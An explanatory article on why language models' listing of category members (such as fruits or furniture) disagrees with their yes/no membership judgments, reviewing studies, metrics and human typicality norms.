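# Why language models list a category's members and judge membership inconsistently

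## Listing a category's members and judging membership

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. People ask language models to name members of a category ("name a fruit") and to judge whether something belongs to it ("is an olive a fruit?"). The two sets of answers should agree, and they mostly do when they come from a person who knows what fruit is. Language models are less consistent, even for everyday categories like fruit and furniture.

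*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of this inconsistency from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Given "Complete the sentence: Olives are a kind of", the model's most likely next word is "fruit", but when asked "Do you think olives are fruit?", it answers No. When asked whether poodles are mammals, the model gives Yes a higher probability than No, yet it is fairly unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". Ranked by how likely the model is to produce the category, the poodle–mammal pair is only 554th in the data set, behind other pairs that also get a strong Yes.

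Researchers call the model a generator when the prompt asks it to produce an answer, and a validator when the prompt supplies an answer and asks whether it is correct. Both roles use the same network with the same weights, and only the prompt differs. The generator–validator gap is the disagreement between what the model produces as a generator and what it accepts as a validator.

### Reading an answer from probabilities

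Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and both kinds of answer come from the probabilities of the next token. For the generator, Rodriguez and colleagues use the probability of the candidate answer's first token. For the validator, they write a question that ends in "Answer:" and compare the total probability of "Yes" in its various spellings with that of "No". Nearly all the probability falls on these "Yes" and "No" tokens. If a model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, they first give it four solved examples (robins are birds, yes; bees are furniture, no) to show the format.

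This scoring method works for any candidate, including ones the model would almost never produce. Researchers can measure how likely the model is to answer "pomegranate" without having to sample thousands of answers.

Researchers usually convert the probabilities to log-odds:

log-odds(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

Even odds have a log-odds of zero. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives log 9, or about 2.2, and a probability of 0.1 gives −2.2. The scale is most useful for comparing small probabilities. Suppose a prompt that asks for a fruit gives "peach" a probability of 0.02 and "pomegranate" 0.0002. Both probabilities are close to zero, but their log-odds are −3.9 and −8.5, which makes the hundredfold difference easier to see. The validator's score in *RankAlign* is a slight variant, the logarithm of the ratio of the total probability for Yes to the total for No. If Yes gets 0.72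 and No gets 0.08, the ratio is 9 and the score is again 2.2. The 0.20 that went to other tokens doesn't enter the calculation.

A log-odds score of zero is the line between Yes and No for the validator, but it has no such meaning for the generator, because the probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to one and correct answers therefore compete with each other. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, illustrates this with the question "What's an example of a noble gas?", which has seven correct answers. A generator that spread its probability evenly over them would give each one 1/7, a log-odds of −1.8, so every correct answer would score below zero. Real generators spread probability less evenly, and helium will come up far more often than oganesson, a synthetic element that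 few people ever mention. The validator can answer Yes to all seven with near certainty because its answers don't compete. A low generator score alone is therefore poor evidence that the model treats an item as a non-member, and any formal measure of the gap between generator and validator has to account for this.

### Listing, naming and judging

An olive is a kind of fruit. Linguists call the broader term, "fruit", the hypernym and the narrower term, "olive", the hyponym. Psychologists are more likely to call the olive an exemplar, meaning a member of the category. A prompt can give either term and ask for the other, which makes two generator tasks.

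| Task | What the prompt gives | What the model supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | a category | a member | "An example of a fruit is a" |
| Naming | an item | its category | "Olives are a kind of" |
| Judging | both | Yes or No | "Is an olive a kind of fruit?" |

The 2025 work used naming prompts, and the 2026 work used listing prompts. Both opening examples involve naming, which leaves open what happens when their prompts are reversed.

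A model that readily completes "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit" may still rank "olive" far down when it lists fruits. This is because few other categories are likely completions for olives, while dozens of fruits, such as apples and oranges, are likelier examples than olives. Suppose the model also answers "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. That answer contradicts its completion of the first prompt, but it would not conflict with a list that seldom includes olives. Changing the prompt would therefore hide the contradiction without any change in the model.

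The poodle case still holds when the model lists a category's members instead of naming a member's category, but probably for a different reason. In naming, "mammal" is presumably less likely than "dog" and "animal", which are just as true but sit at other levels of the same hierarchy. In listing, "poodle" would be less likely than "dog" and than other mammals, such as whales and horses. A low naming score can thus reflect which level of description the model tends to use, while a low listing score can reflect which members it tends to produce first, so a result on one task should not be treated as a result on the other.

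The data also differ. Most prompts in the 2025 work have only a few candidate answers. In 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to rank many candidates under a single prompt, so they could not test directly on the earlier data and built a new dataset.

### Typicality and the human norms

The categories in that new set come from psychology. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Eleanor Rosch (1975) argued against the view that a category has a sharp boundary and members that all belong equally. She chose ten categories of concrete, picturable things in common use in English: fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing. For each category, 209 students rated how well 50 to 60 items fitted their idea of it. The instructions explained that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, regardless of which one a person likes more.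 Ratings ran from 1, for a very good example, to 7, for a very poor fit or something that was not a member at all.

These ratings measure typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. People agree closely about it. When Rosch randomly split her raters in half, the two groups' average ratings correlated at .97 or higher in every category.

Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, repeated the exercise with Rosch's ten categories and eighteen more, with 50 students rating each. Their averages correlated with hers at .93 for fruit, though only at .71 for birds. Some of their ratings show the range from clear members to doubtful ones:

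| Category | Clear | Middling | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | orange 1.14 | watermelon 3.12 | tomato 5.28 |
| Vehicle | car 1.12 | boat 3.68 | skates 5.90 |
| Weapon | pistol 1.40 | arrow 3.48 | automobile 6.18 |
| Metal | iron 1.24 | tungsten 3.52 | calcium 5.98 |

The last column shows why typicality cannot stand in for membership. Calcium is a metal, while an automobile is not ordinarily a weapon, though it can be used as one. The two get nearly the same rating because the bottom of the scale combines bad examples with non-examples. Scoring a model's yes/no answers against these norms therefore requires a cutoff. Rodriguez and colleagues chose one for Rosch's categories, then used another model, GPT-5, to supply extra non-members, since most of the original items were real members. They concede that the cutoff is partly subjective but defend it by noting that models' validators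 separate the two sides well. This gives the cutoff some support, but the reasoning is slightly circular when the validator is itself being tested.

People are also inconsistent about borderline items. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked thirty students to judge whether an item belonged to a category for 540 pairs, then to judge them all again in a second session. The students consistently counted chairs as furniture and cucumbers as not furniture. On items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers. Thompson Rivers University's *8.1 The Elements of Cognition*, a textbook chapter, reports that up to 22% of answers changed for borderline items, and one of its sample questions is whether an olive is a fruit. Olives also come last of twenty fruits in a table that Macmillan reprints from a 1975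 study by Rosch and Carolyn Mervis. Gemma's No about olives is therefore botanically wrong, but people are unsteady about this item too, so the error is much less odd than listing apples as fruit and then denying it would be.

Psychologists also have human data on listing, and have had it for longer. The first such norms in the United States date from 1957. Rosch took her items from William Battig and William Montague's 1969 set, as did Uyeda and Mandler. For a recent British set, *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories* (Banks and Connell, 2022), sixty native speakers of English named aloud as many members of a category as they could in 60 seconds. The norms record how many people named each item, how early it came on average, and how many people named it first. The number who named it first is the nearest human counterpart to a model's next-token probability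 after a listing prompt.

A few answers dominate such lists, and many others rarely appear. Banks and Connell counted 2,445 category-member pairs that at least two people produced, and about 3,000 more that only one person produced. Lists also change with time and place in ways that membership does not. In 1969, Americans asked for a type of dance most often named the waltz, the frug, the twist and the foxtrot. By 2004, the top four were ballet, tango, salsa and hip hop, although the waltz still counted as a dance.

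Typicality helps to predict what people list and how early, as Banks and Connell note from earlier work, but the match is loose. Uyeda and Mandler took the first thirty entries for each category from the 1969 listing norms, so some of Battig and Montague's participants had listed "automobile" as a weapon and "doctor" as a member of the clergy. A later group of students rated those items 6.18 and 6.32 on a 7-point scale, where high ratings meant poor examples. Because different people did the listing and the rating, these results don't show that any individual was inconsistent, but they do show that the two tasks gave different results in humans well before anyone tried them on a language model.

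### One representation or separate routes

Two hypotheses could explain why a model's two answers disagree. The first is that the model has a single internal representation of the category but reads it out differently for a listing prompt and a yes/no question, with each method adding its own distortion. For instance, listing might favor common words, and the model might lean towards No whatever the question is about. The second is that listing and judging use separate internal routes. A listing prompt might draw on associations between "fruit" and the words that tend to follow it in text, while a yes/no question might trigger a comparison between two words already in the question. The two routes would agree most of the time because the model learned both from the same text.

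Rodriguez and colleagues supply what amounts to an exact version of the single-representation idea, although they present it as a model of a rational agent and say plainly that language models are not such agents. The agent is unsure which answers are correct, so it spreads its confidence over many complete views of the matter. Each view v marks every possible answer as valid or not. The validator's probability for an answer y is the agent's total confidence in the views that mark y as valid:

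p_V(y) = Σ p(v), over the views v in which y is valid

To generate, the agent picks one of the answers that are valid in a view, with probability π(y | v):

p_G(y) = Σ p(v) · π(y | v), over the same views

Since π is never more than 1, p_G(y) can never exceed p_V(y), so only one of the two opening disagreements can be a real inconsistency for this agent. Accepting an answer while rarely producing it is consistent. For example, the agent may be certain that oganesson is a noble gas and still mention it once in a thousand times. Producing an answer and then rejecting it is inconsistent only if p_G(y) exceeds p_V(y). If the agent assigns 0.3 to "fruit" and 0.4 to Yes, it can answer No about olives and still be coherent, but it would be incoherent if it assigned 0.6 to "fruit". Even if a real model violates the inequality, the cause might be how a prompt elicits the answer, so the violation does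 not establish separate routes.

Behaviour alone can't easily distinguish the two hypotheses, because both are compatible with a good deal of agreement and a good deal of conflict between a model's lists and its judgments. Their predictions differ more when researchers intervene inside the model. If both tasks use a single representation, changing it should shift both what the model lists and what it accepts, whereas separate routes should make it possible to change one without the other. The tasks could also share an early stage and use separate later ones, and experiments inside models provide evidence about how much they share.

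The answer affects what it means to say that a model "believes" something. In 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues hoped that closing the gap would produce models that report their underlying beliefs more consistently. The 2026 paper treats the validator's probability as the model's current "belief", but acknowledges that language models have no internally consistent belief about which answers are right. If one representation underlies both answers, "belief" can refer to that representation, and the practical problem is to correct for the distortions of each prompt. If the routes are separate, "the model believes that olives are fruit" is incomplete without specifying the prompt it is based on. Training the two answers to agree would then create a consistent belief rather than help the model report an existing one.

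## How disagreement between listing and judging is measured

The most direct way to measure the gap is to have a model answer a question and then ask the same model whether the answer is right. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a benchmark. The paper opens with an example from September 2023, when ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15 but replied False to "7+8=15, True or False".

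### Counting agreement

The measure has four components: a generator query, the generator's response, a validator query that contains this response, and the validator's response. None of the six tasks it was used on concerns categories, but it can easily be applied to them. The generator query might be "Name a fruit", the generator's response "olive", the validator query "Is an olive a fruit?" and the validator's response "No". This pair of responses scores 0 because they disagree, whereas a "Yes" from the validator would have scored 1. The model's consistency is its average score over many questions.

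In this simple form of the measure, a validator that always outputs Yes scores 100%. Li and colleagues prevent this by making the consistent reply unpredictable, in one of two ways depending on the task.

For arithmetic and harmful questions, a random variable r decides whether the query asks the generator for a correct answer (r = 1) or an incorrect one (r = −1). The validator's reply v is 1 for True and −1 for False, and the pair is consistent if v = r. With fruit, the generator would have to name a fruit on some trials and a non-fruit on others. If it named an olive as a fruit and a hammer as a non-fruit, a consistent validator would accept the olive as a fruit and reject the hammer. Because of the randomisation, a validator that always answers True scores only about 50%. However, the measure also tests whether the generator can produce wrong answers on request. If the generator gives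 "tomato" as a non-fruit and the validator then classifies tomatoes as fruit, the pair counts as inconsistent, even if the generator just failed to follow the instruction.

The trivia and rewriting tasks instead present two options in random order, so always picking A scores about 50%. In the trivia task, the model writes a correct answer and a misleading one, then has to pick the correct one when they are labelled A and B. This format is more lenient than a yes/no question. A model that answers "no" when asked whether olives are fruit could still choose "olive" over "hammer" when asked which is a fruit, so a forced choice would miss Gemma-2-2B's contradiction about olives.

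In June 2023, GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1% of the time on average, text-davinci-003 77.0%, GPT-4 75.8% and the open model Alpaca-30B 59.9%. Consistency varied widely by task. GPT-4 reached 95.3% on trivia but only 52.0%, close to guessing, on prompts that gave it a persona and then a task that conflicted with it. All four models are long out of date, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

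Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, applied a binary measure to ten newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their concepts come from benchmark questions, so they are things like Bayes' rule more often than fruit or furniture. Three of their twelve tests are close to listing:

| What the model produces | What it then has to confirm | Average agreement | After chance correction |
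|---|---|---|---|
| one example of a concept | that the example is valid | 94% | 0.89 |
| one non-example | that the example is invalid | 83% | 0.67 |
| a list of examples | that all of them are valid | 80% | 0.60 |

A list fails if the model rejects any one item, so the figure for lists can be lower even if the models disagree no more about each item. A model that accepted each of its items 98% of the time, independently, would accept every item in a ten-item list only 82% of the time. The listing prompt also contains a faulty sample answer, which gives rose, sunflower and daisy as examples of the concept "tulip". A model that copied this pattern would produce a list that it should reject.

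The chance correction rescales agreement so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance is 1/2 for all three tests. This makes them comparable with multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds less often, but a validator that always said Yes would still score a perfect 1, which is the problem that worried Li and colleagues. The consistent reply is Yes in all three tests, even for non-examples, because the question there is whether the text is an *invalid* example. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say Yes. That tendency can't fully explain the results, since Mistral Large confirmed only 28% of its own non-examples.

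*The Future of Facts* (2026), which studies factual questions, uses a stricter standard, crediting a verifier only for accuracy above what it would get by always giving the more likely verdict. If one in ten proposed answers is wrong, always saying Yes is 90% accurate, so only accuracy above 90% counts.

Li and colleagues point out that agreement can also be shared error. A model that calls a whale a fish and then confirms it is consistent. *Verification Mirage* (2026) finds evidence of this in questions about medical images. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers without knowing which model had written each one. After adjusting for how permissive each judge was and how plausible each writer's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, and some of it probably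 comes from the generator and the validator failing on the same items.

### Correlating the two scores

A binary measure of this kind covers only the answers that the model gives. If Gemma-2-2B completes "A poodle is a kind of" with "dog" and then confirms that a poodle is a dog, the measure records agreement, but it doesn't test whether the model also accepts that a poodle is a mammal. This gap matters because people also use models to judge answers from other sources.

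In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues therefore compare the generator's and validator's log-odds scores for every candidate answer. Written out for an item z (poodle) and a candidate category y (mammal), the two scores are:

generator: l_G(z, y) = log( p(A | G(z)) / (1 − p(A | G(z))) )

validator: l_V(z, y) = log( Σ p(Yes tokens | V(z, y)) / Σ p(No tokens | V(z, y)) )

G(z) is the naming prompt, V(z, y) is the yes/no question, and A is the first token of the category's name. The sums cover four spellings each of Yes and No, capitalized or lowercase, with or without a leading space. These spellings are separate tokens, and a model divides its probability among them, so counting only one would understate the answer's probability by an amount that could vary between questions.

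Using only the first token of the category's name keeps the generator score simple, and the researchers found this token highly informative in most cases. However, it can't distinguish two names that begin with the same word. The researchers' categories include both "kitchen equipment" and "kitchen tool", so a whisk would get the same generator score for both, while the validator can score them differently. In the 2026 follow-up, Rodriguez and colleagues add up the log probabilities of all the answer's tokens, which can separate such names but tends to give long answers lower scores than short ones.

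The measure is the Pearson correlation between the two scores, which shows how closely the points on a scatter plot follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect falling line. *RankAlign* reports the correlation multiplied by 100, first for all pairs and then separately for the correct and incorrect pairs.

### The hypernym test

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) built the item-category pairs for *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They started from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object with their categories, and extracted 2,016 correct pairs covering 44 categories and 1,281 items. They then added an equal number of incorrect pairs, taking half of each category's wrong items from the non-members most similar to it and half from the least similar. For "bird", a bee is a similar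 non-member and a cabinet is a dissimilar one.

*RankAlign* used 1,000 of these pairs as its standard test set. The results below are for models before any training to make them consistent.

| Model | Naming prompt | All pairs | Correct pairs | Incorrect pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | "Complete the sentence: poodles are a kind of" | 76.4 | 54.8 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "I love poodles and other" | 68.4 | 22.8 | 35.9 |
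| Gemma-2-2B | a long sentence about what a teacher used to say | 53.6 | 21.8 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | "Complete the sentence: poodles are a kind of" | 78.5 | 55.7 | 44.1 |

The wording of the yes/no question changed along with the naming prompt, so the table can't show which change lowered the correlation. The correlation also depends on which pairs are tested. With the standard prompts, the same Gemma model's correlation among incorrect pairs was 67.3 when the test covered only ten categories of man-made things, such as vehicles and jewelry, and 32.5 on another selection of 419 pairs. A figure like 45.1 therefore depends on the prompts and pairs as well as the model.

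In the standard test, the correlation between generator and validator scores is much higher over all pairs than within the correct or incorrect pairs alone. This happens because Gemma is good at telling correct pairs from incorrect ones, so correct pairs tend to get high scores from both generator and validator, while incorrect pairs tend to get low scores from both. On a scatter plot, the two groups form clouds at the top right and bottom left, and a line through both fits well even if the scores are only weakly correlated within each cloud.

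A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are equally many correct and incorrect pairs, with the same spread and the same correlation r inside each group. Suppose also that the averages of the two groups lie d standard deviations apart on both scores. The correlation over all pairs is then:

ρ = (r + d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

If the correlation within each group, r, is 0.5 and the groups are 2.1 standard deviations apart, ρ is 0.76, close to Gemma's value. But ρ is also 0.76 if r is zero and the groups are 3.6 standard deviations apart. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* reports a simulation in which two groups of 100 points had correlations of 0.01 and 0.08 separately, and 0.76 when merged.

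*RankAlign* reports the separate correlations for this reason. The correlation for incorrect pairs may still be somewhat inflated, because that group is itself a mixture. Both scores are probably lower for a cabinet as a bird than for a bee as a bird, which would create two smaller clouds of points within the larger one.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a score separates correct from incorrect items. The curve plots the share of correct items accepted against the share of incorrect items accepted at every possible cutoff. The area under it equals the chance that a random correct item scores higher than a random incorrect one. For example, if a validator gives three fruits scores of 4, 3 and 1, and two non-fruits scores of 2 and −1, the fruit scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a fruit and a non-fruit, so the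 AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. Gemma-2-2B's validator reached 97.0% on the hypernym test.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a validator that leans towards No can have a high AUROC and still reject many real members. In the 2026 follow-up, Gemma-2-9B's validator had an AUROC of 94.9% on Rosch's categories, but got only 87.1% of items right when a score above zero counted as Yes.

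### Perfect agreement with a poor correlation

The binary measure and the correlation can come apart completely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model names five fruits over many runs of a listing prompt and then judges each of them:

| Fruit | Probability in listing | Generator log-odds | Validator score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.40 | −0.4 | 2.0 | Yes |
| banana | 0.20 | −1.4 | 3.5 | Yes |
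| pear | 0.05 | −2.9 | 2.4 | Yes |
| mango | 0.02 | −3.9 | 3.9 | Yes |
| fig | 0.01 | −4.6 | 2.2 | Yes |

The validator accepts everything the generator produced, so binary agreement is 100%. But the correlation between the two score columns is about −0.2, because the validator gives its highest score to mango, which the generator seldom names, and its lowest to apple, which the generator names most often.

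Whether this model has a problem is debatable. If nearly all the probability falls on Yes and No, a validator score of 2.0 means the probability of Yes is about 88%, and a score of 3.9 means it is about 98%. The model accepts all five fruits with confidence, and the poor correlation reflects small differences among confident answers. In 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues argued that a consistent model needs correlated scores across all answers. In 2026 the follow-up paper argued that the scores should not generally correlate linearly unless researchers first adjust for competition between correct answers and for how common each answer is.

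If we add an absurd candidate, "hammer", with a listing probability of 0.00001 (a log-odds of −11.5) and a validator score of −6, the correlation over the six items jumps to 0.89, although the values for the five fruits haven't changed. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* warns that a single distant point can inflate a Pearson correlation in this way. The same effect occurs on a larger scale when the hypernym test mixes real birds with cabinets.

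The correlation can also stay the same when agreement falls. Subtracting 5 from every validator score in the table would make the model reject all five fruits, so binary agreement would drop from 100% to zero. The correlation would not change, because shifting every point down by the same amount does not affect how well the points fit a line.

Rodriguez and colleagues also calculated a binary rate for the hypernym task, using the simple version without randomisation. This rate is the share of a model's own top answers to which its validator answers Yes. Gemma-2-2B scored 92.7% and Llama-3.2-3B scored 5.0%, yet their correlations were nearly equal, at 76.4 and 78.5. One explanation is that Llama's validator was heavily biased towards No but still ranked the pairs well, which would fit its AUROC of 95.9%. Another is that Llama often continued "poodles are a kind of" with a word that isn't a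 category, such as "small", and its validator correctly answered No. The published figures fit either explanation. Either way, a reader who saw only the correlations would think the two models were about equally consistent.

The olive and poodle examples show the same trade-off on single items. "Fruit" is Gemma's most likely next word after the olive prompt, so the binary measure includes it and counts Gemma's No as a failure. That contradiction barely changes a correlation over 1,000 pairs. The binary measure leaves out the poodle–mammal pair unless the model says "mammal". The pair is always included in the correlation, where it counts as a mismatch only relative to the other pairs.

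This comparison with other pairs is also difficult to interpret because *RankAlign* pools scores from different prompts. It includes the generator's score for "mammal" after a poodle prompt and its score for "food" after a kebab prompt in the same calculation, so differences between prompts can raise or lower the correlation. The 2026 follow-up calculates the correlation separately for each prompt and averages the results, which tests more directly whether a model's ranking of possible fruits matches its judgments about them. On Rosch's ten categories, with listing prompts, Gemma-2-9B's raw correlation was only 31.5. The difference from 76.4 can't be attributed to pooling alone, because the model, task and candidates also changed, and part of the low figure reflects how common the words are.

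## Why a model lists some members and not others

A model can answer with certainty that a quince is a fruit and still almost never name quince when asked for an example of a fruit. This is partly because the possible answers share a fixed total probability, so a higher probability for "apple" leaves less for "quince".

Different wordings of the same answer also compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle, and only the whirlpool bath is sensible. But "bathtub" is much more likely when the model answers without options, which leaves little probability for "whirlpool bath", so picking the most probable option can give the wrong answer. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada"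 as the most populous nation in North America, but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

To correct for this, they divided an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short stub such as "? the answer is:". A rare phrase has a low probability after the stub, so this method credits the phrase for how much the question raises its probability. The change in scoring alone raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on the test that contains the bath question. But on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%.

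Models sometimes omit the right answer even when a question has only one, so competition between correct answers can't explain every omission. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models about 1,700 questions with a single right answer, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared, yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored it above every wrong candidate. This suggests that a model can leave an item out of a very long list even though it has the information to recognize it. However, the questions weren't about categories, and the classifier's score is not the model's own Yes or No.

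### A few exemplars dominate

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, up to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Most models answered each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, hammer 95% of the tools and carrot 92% of the vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. The one-word limit doesn't seem to cause this concentration. When Parikh removed it and counted the first answer in each reply, oak still made up 95% of the trees, and apple made up 84% of the answers in its category.

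People spread their answers more widely. For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American norms from around 2004 that record what each person said first. The top answer took 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of the people's. The models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Some single items differ far more than the averages do:

| Category | Answer | Share of models' answers | Share of people's first answers |
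|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | oak | 95% | 31% |
| Fruit | orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Vegetable | tomato | 0.2% | 11% |
| Occupation | doctor | 32% | 33% |
| Country | United States | 0.2% | 66% |

The result in the last row has an obvious cause, since people tend to name their own country and a model doesn't have one. The fact that tomatoes are botanically fruit might explain why the models leave them out, but there is no similar explanation for leaving out oranges.

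The comparison is loose. The people were all undergraduates and listed as many members as they could, while the models gave one word. Each model also contributed up to eight answers, compared with one per person. Parikh therefore repeated the analysis with one vote per model on the 14 categories with full human data, and the gap remained. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's.

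Word frequency only partly explains which members a model lists. Within a category, words that are more common in ordinary text tend to be given more often (the average rank correlation is 0.30), but the models' top answer was the most common word among the answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in ordinary text, yet it accounted for 4 of 828 vegetables. If models had picked among these answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have made up 12% of the total on average, but it made up 63%.

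Typicality could also explain the models' answers, but it fits some categories better than others. The students in Uyeda and Mandler's study rated oak the best example of a tree and carrot the best example of a vegetable, which fits the models' answers well. For fruit, however, they rated orange (1.14) slightly ahead of apple (1.18), and mango came only 23rd of 30. Models almost never say "orange", while mango accounts for 77% of the answers other than apple. The ratings date from 1980, and mangoes may have become more familiar to Americans since then, but oranges are still familiar too.

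Asking for something less obvious mostly makes the answers concentrate on a different word. When Parikh prompted 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, the answers included only 12 different fruits, and 78% were durian or rambutan.

Some of this preference exists before a model learns to hold a conversation. Parikh examined four open base models, which have only learned to predict text, and compared the probabilities they gave to each category's most popular answers, usually about six per category. The base models ranked the overall favorite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, further training on example answers left that percentage unchanged but raised the favorite's share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58. This suggests that later training strengthens a preference the model learned from ordinary text, at least in open models of this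 kind.

The models named oranges in only 3 of 828 answers, a log-odds of −5.6. They would presumably still accept oranges as fruit, though Parikh did not ask them for any judgments.

### Invented members

Lists can also include things that don't exist. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers and eight open models to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses. These categories are one level more specific than "fruit" or "furniture", and their members often have names of two or more words.

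The researchers counted a model's exemplar as valid if the phrase occurred at least once in a large collection of Italian web text. On average, 67% of the exemplars were valid. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest rate at 82%, while Mistral-7B had only 53%. Across models, food exemplars were valid most often (85%) and plant exemplars least often (52%).

Many of the failures look like a real name with one part swapped. Llama-3.1-70B started from real firs such as the Douglas fir and produced a "red California fir", which doesn't exist. It also turned the five-armed candelabrum into one with thirteen arms. Other inventions were grammatical but made no sense, such as geraniums with rosemary leaves. A third group described things that could exist but aren't established kinds, such as a hallway dresser.

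The validity test can miss a real but obscure plant that doesn't occur in the web text, and it can pass a common phrase that doesn't name a member of the category. Some models gave the Italian for "calf" as a kind of leg, though a calf is part of a leg. Others gave *piede di porco* as a kind of foot. The phrase literally means "pig's foot", but it is the ordinary Italian name for a crowbar. The 82% therefore measures the share of phrases that people use, which could be higher or lower than the share of true members.

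Even the models' valid exemplars differed from people's. The five exemplars that the best model produced most readily matched 24% of the five that people produced most readily. Some of the mismatch arises because models can name more members of a category than people do. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, named 26 real kinds of orchid, while people named 5.

Pedrotti and colleagues also tested judgments on the same 187 categories, using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, rather than yes/no questions. In one test, they took up to ten exemplars that people had listed, completed the sentence "... are types of" with each of the 187 category names in turn, and counted the version with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. The models chose correctly 84% to 98% of the time, partly because many exemplars contain the category's name, as "Christmas fir" does. The other test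 compared two sentences, one stating that the exemplar that came to people most readily was a type of the category, and the other stating this of the exemplar that came least readily. The first sentence had lower perplexity in 42% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the size of the category, where guessing would give 50%.

All of these exemplars came from people. The researchers never checked whether Llama would accept the red California fir it had just listed, so the study doesn't show whether the members it invented were inconsistencies or consistent errors. Perplexity has the same weakness as a listing probability. A sentence about shot glasses may have a higher perplexity than one about glass tumblers just because "shot glasses" is a rarer phrase.

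### Correcting the listing score for frequency

A low listing probability can mean either that the model has low confidence that an item belongs to the category or that it rarely produces the word. A useful score would separate the two. In 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues derived one from their model of a rational agent, which divides its confidence among views that each specify all the valid answers. For example, an agent unsure only about olives might have 0.6 confidence in a view where olives are fruit and 0.4 in a view where they aren't.

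As a validator, the agent gives Yes a probability of 0.6, the sum of its confidence in each view that counts olives as fruit. Statisticians call this sum a marginal probability.

To generate an answer, the agent picks a view with probability proportional to its confidence in it, then names something valid in that view. The probability of each answer is therefore an average over the views, weighted by confidence. Suppose the agent names olives 1% of the time when it picks the view that they are fruit. Its confidence in that view is 0.6, so its overall probability of answering "olive" is 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.006. The other view adds nothing because the theory assumes the agent never gives an answer that is wrong in the view it has picked.

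The same agent can also be asked for a wrong answer, something that is not a fruit. It picks a view as before, then names something that view excludes. It has a 0.4 probability of picking a view that excludes olives. If it then names olives 1% of the time, its overall probability of giving "olive" as a wrong answer is 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.004.

Dividing the two generator probabilities gives 0.006 / 0.004 = 1.5. The validator's odds are 0.6 / 0.4, which is also 1.5. The 1% rate at which the agent uses the word cancels out, as would a rate of one in a million.

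The general result follows the same steps. As before, π(y | v) is the chance that the agent names y as a right answer under view v, and π′(y | v) is now the chance that it names y as a wrong one. Since p_G(y) is a sum of π weighted by confidence and p_V(y) is the total of those weights, dividing one by the other gives an average, and the same works for wrong answers:

average of π where y is valid = p_G(y) / p_V(y)

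average of π′ where y is invalid = p_G′(y) / (1 − p_V(y))

Here p_G′ is the probability from the generator that has been asked for a wrong answer. Dividing the second average by the first and rearranging gives the theorem:

p_V(y) / (1 − p_V(y)) = [ p_G(y) / p_G′(y) ] · r(y)

The residual r(y) is the second average divided by the first. In the olive example both averages are 1%, so r is 1. The proof needs p_V to lie strictly between 0 and 1, since otherwise it would divide by zero. Taking logarithms turns the theorem into a sum:

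validator log-odds = log p_G(y) − log p_G′(y) + log r(y)

Rodriguez and colleagues drop the last term and use the rest as a corrected generator score. This score measures how much more likely an item is as a right answer than as a wrong one.

Some invented numbers for "fruit" show what the correction does:

| Item | Probability as a right answer | Probability as a wrong answer | Raw score (log) | Corrected score |
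|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.40 | 0.004 | −0.9 | 4.6 |
| quince | 0.0004 | 0.000004 | −7.8 | 4.6 |
| chair | 0.0008 | 0.08 | −7.1 | −4.6 |

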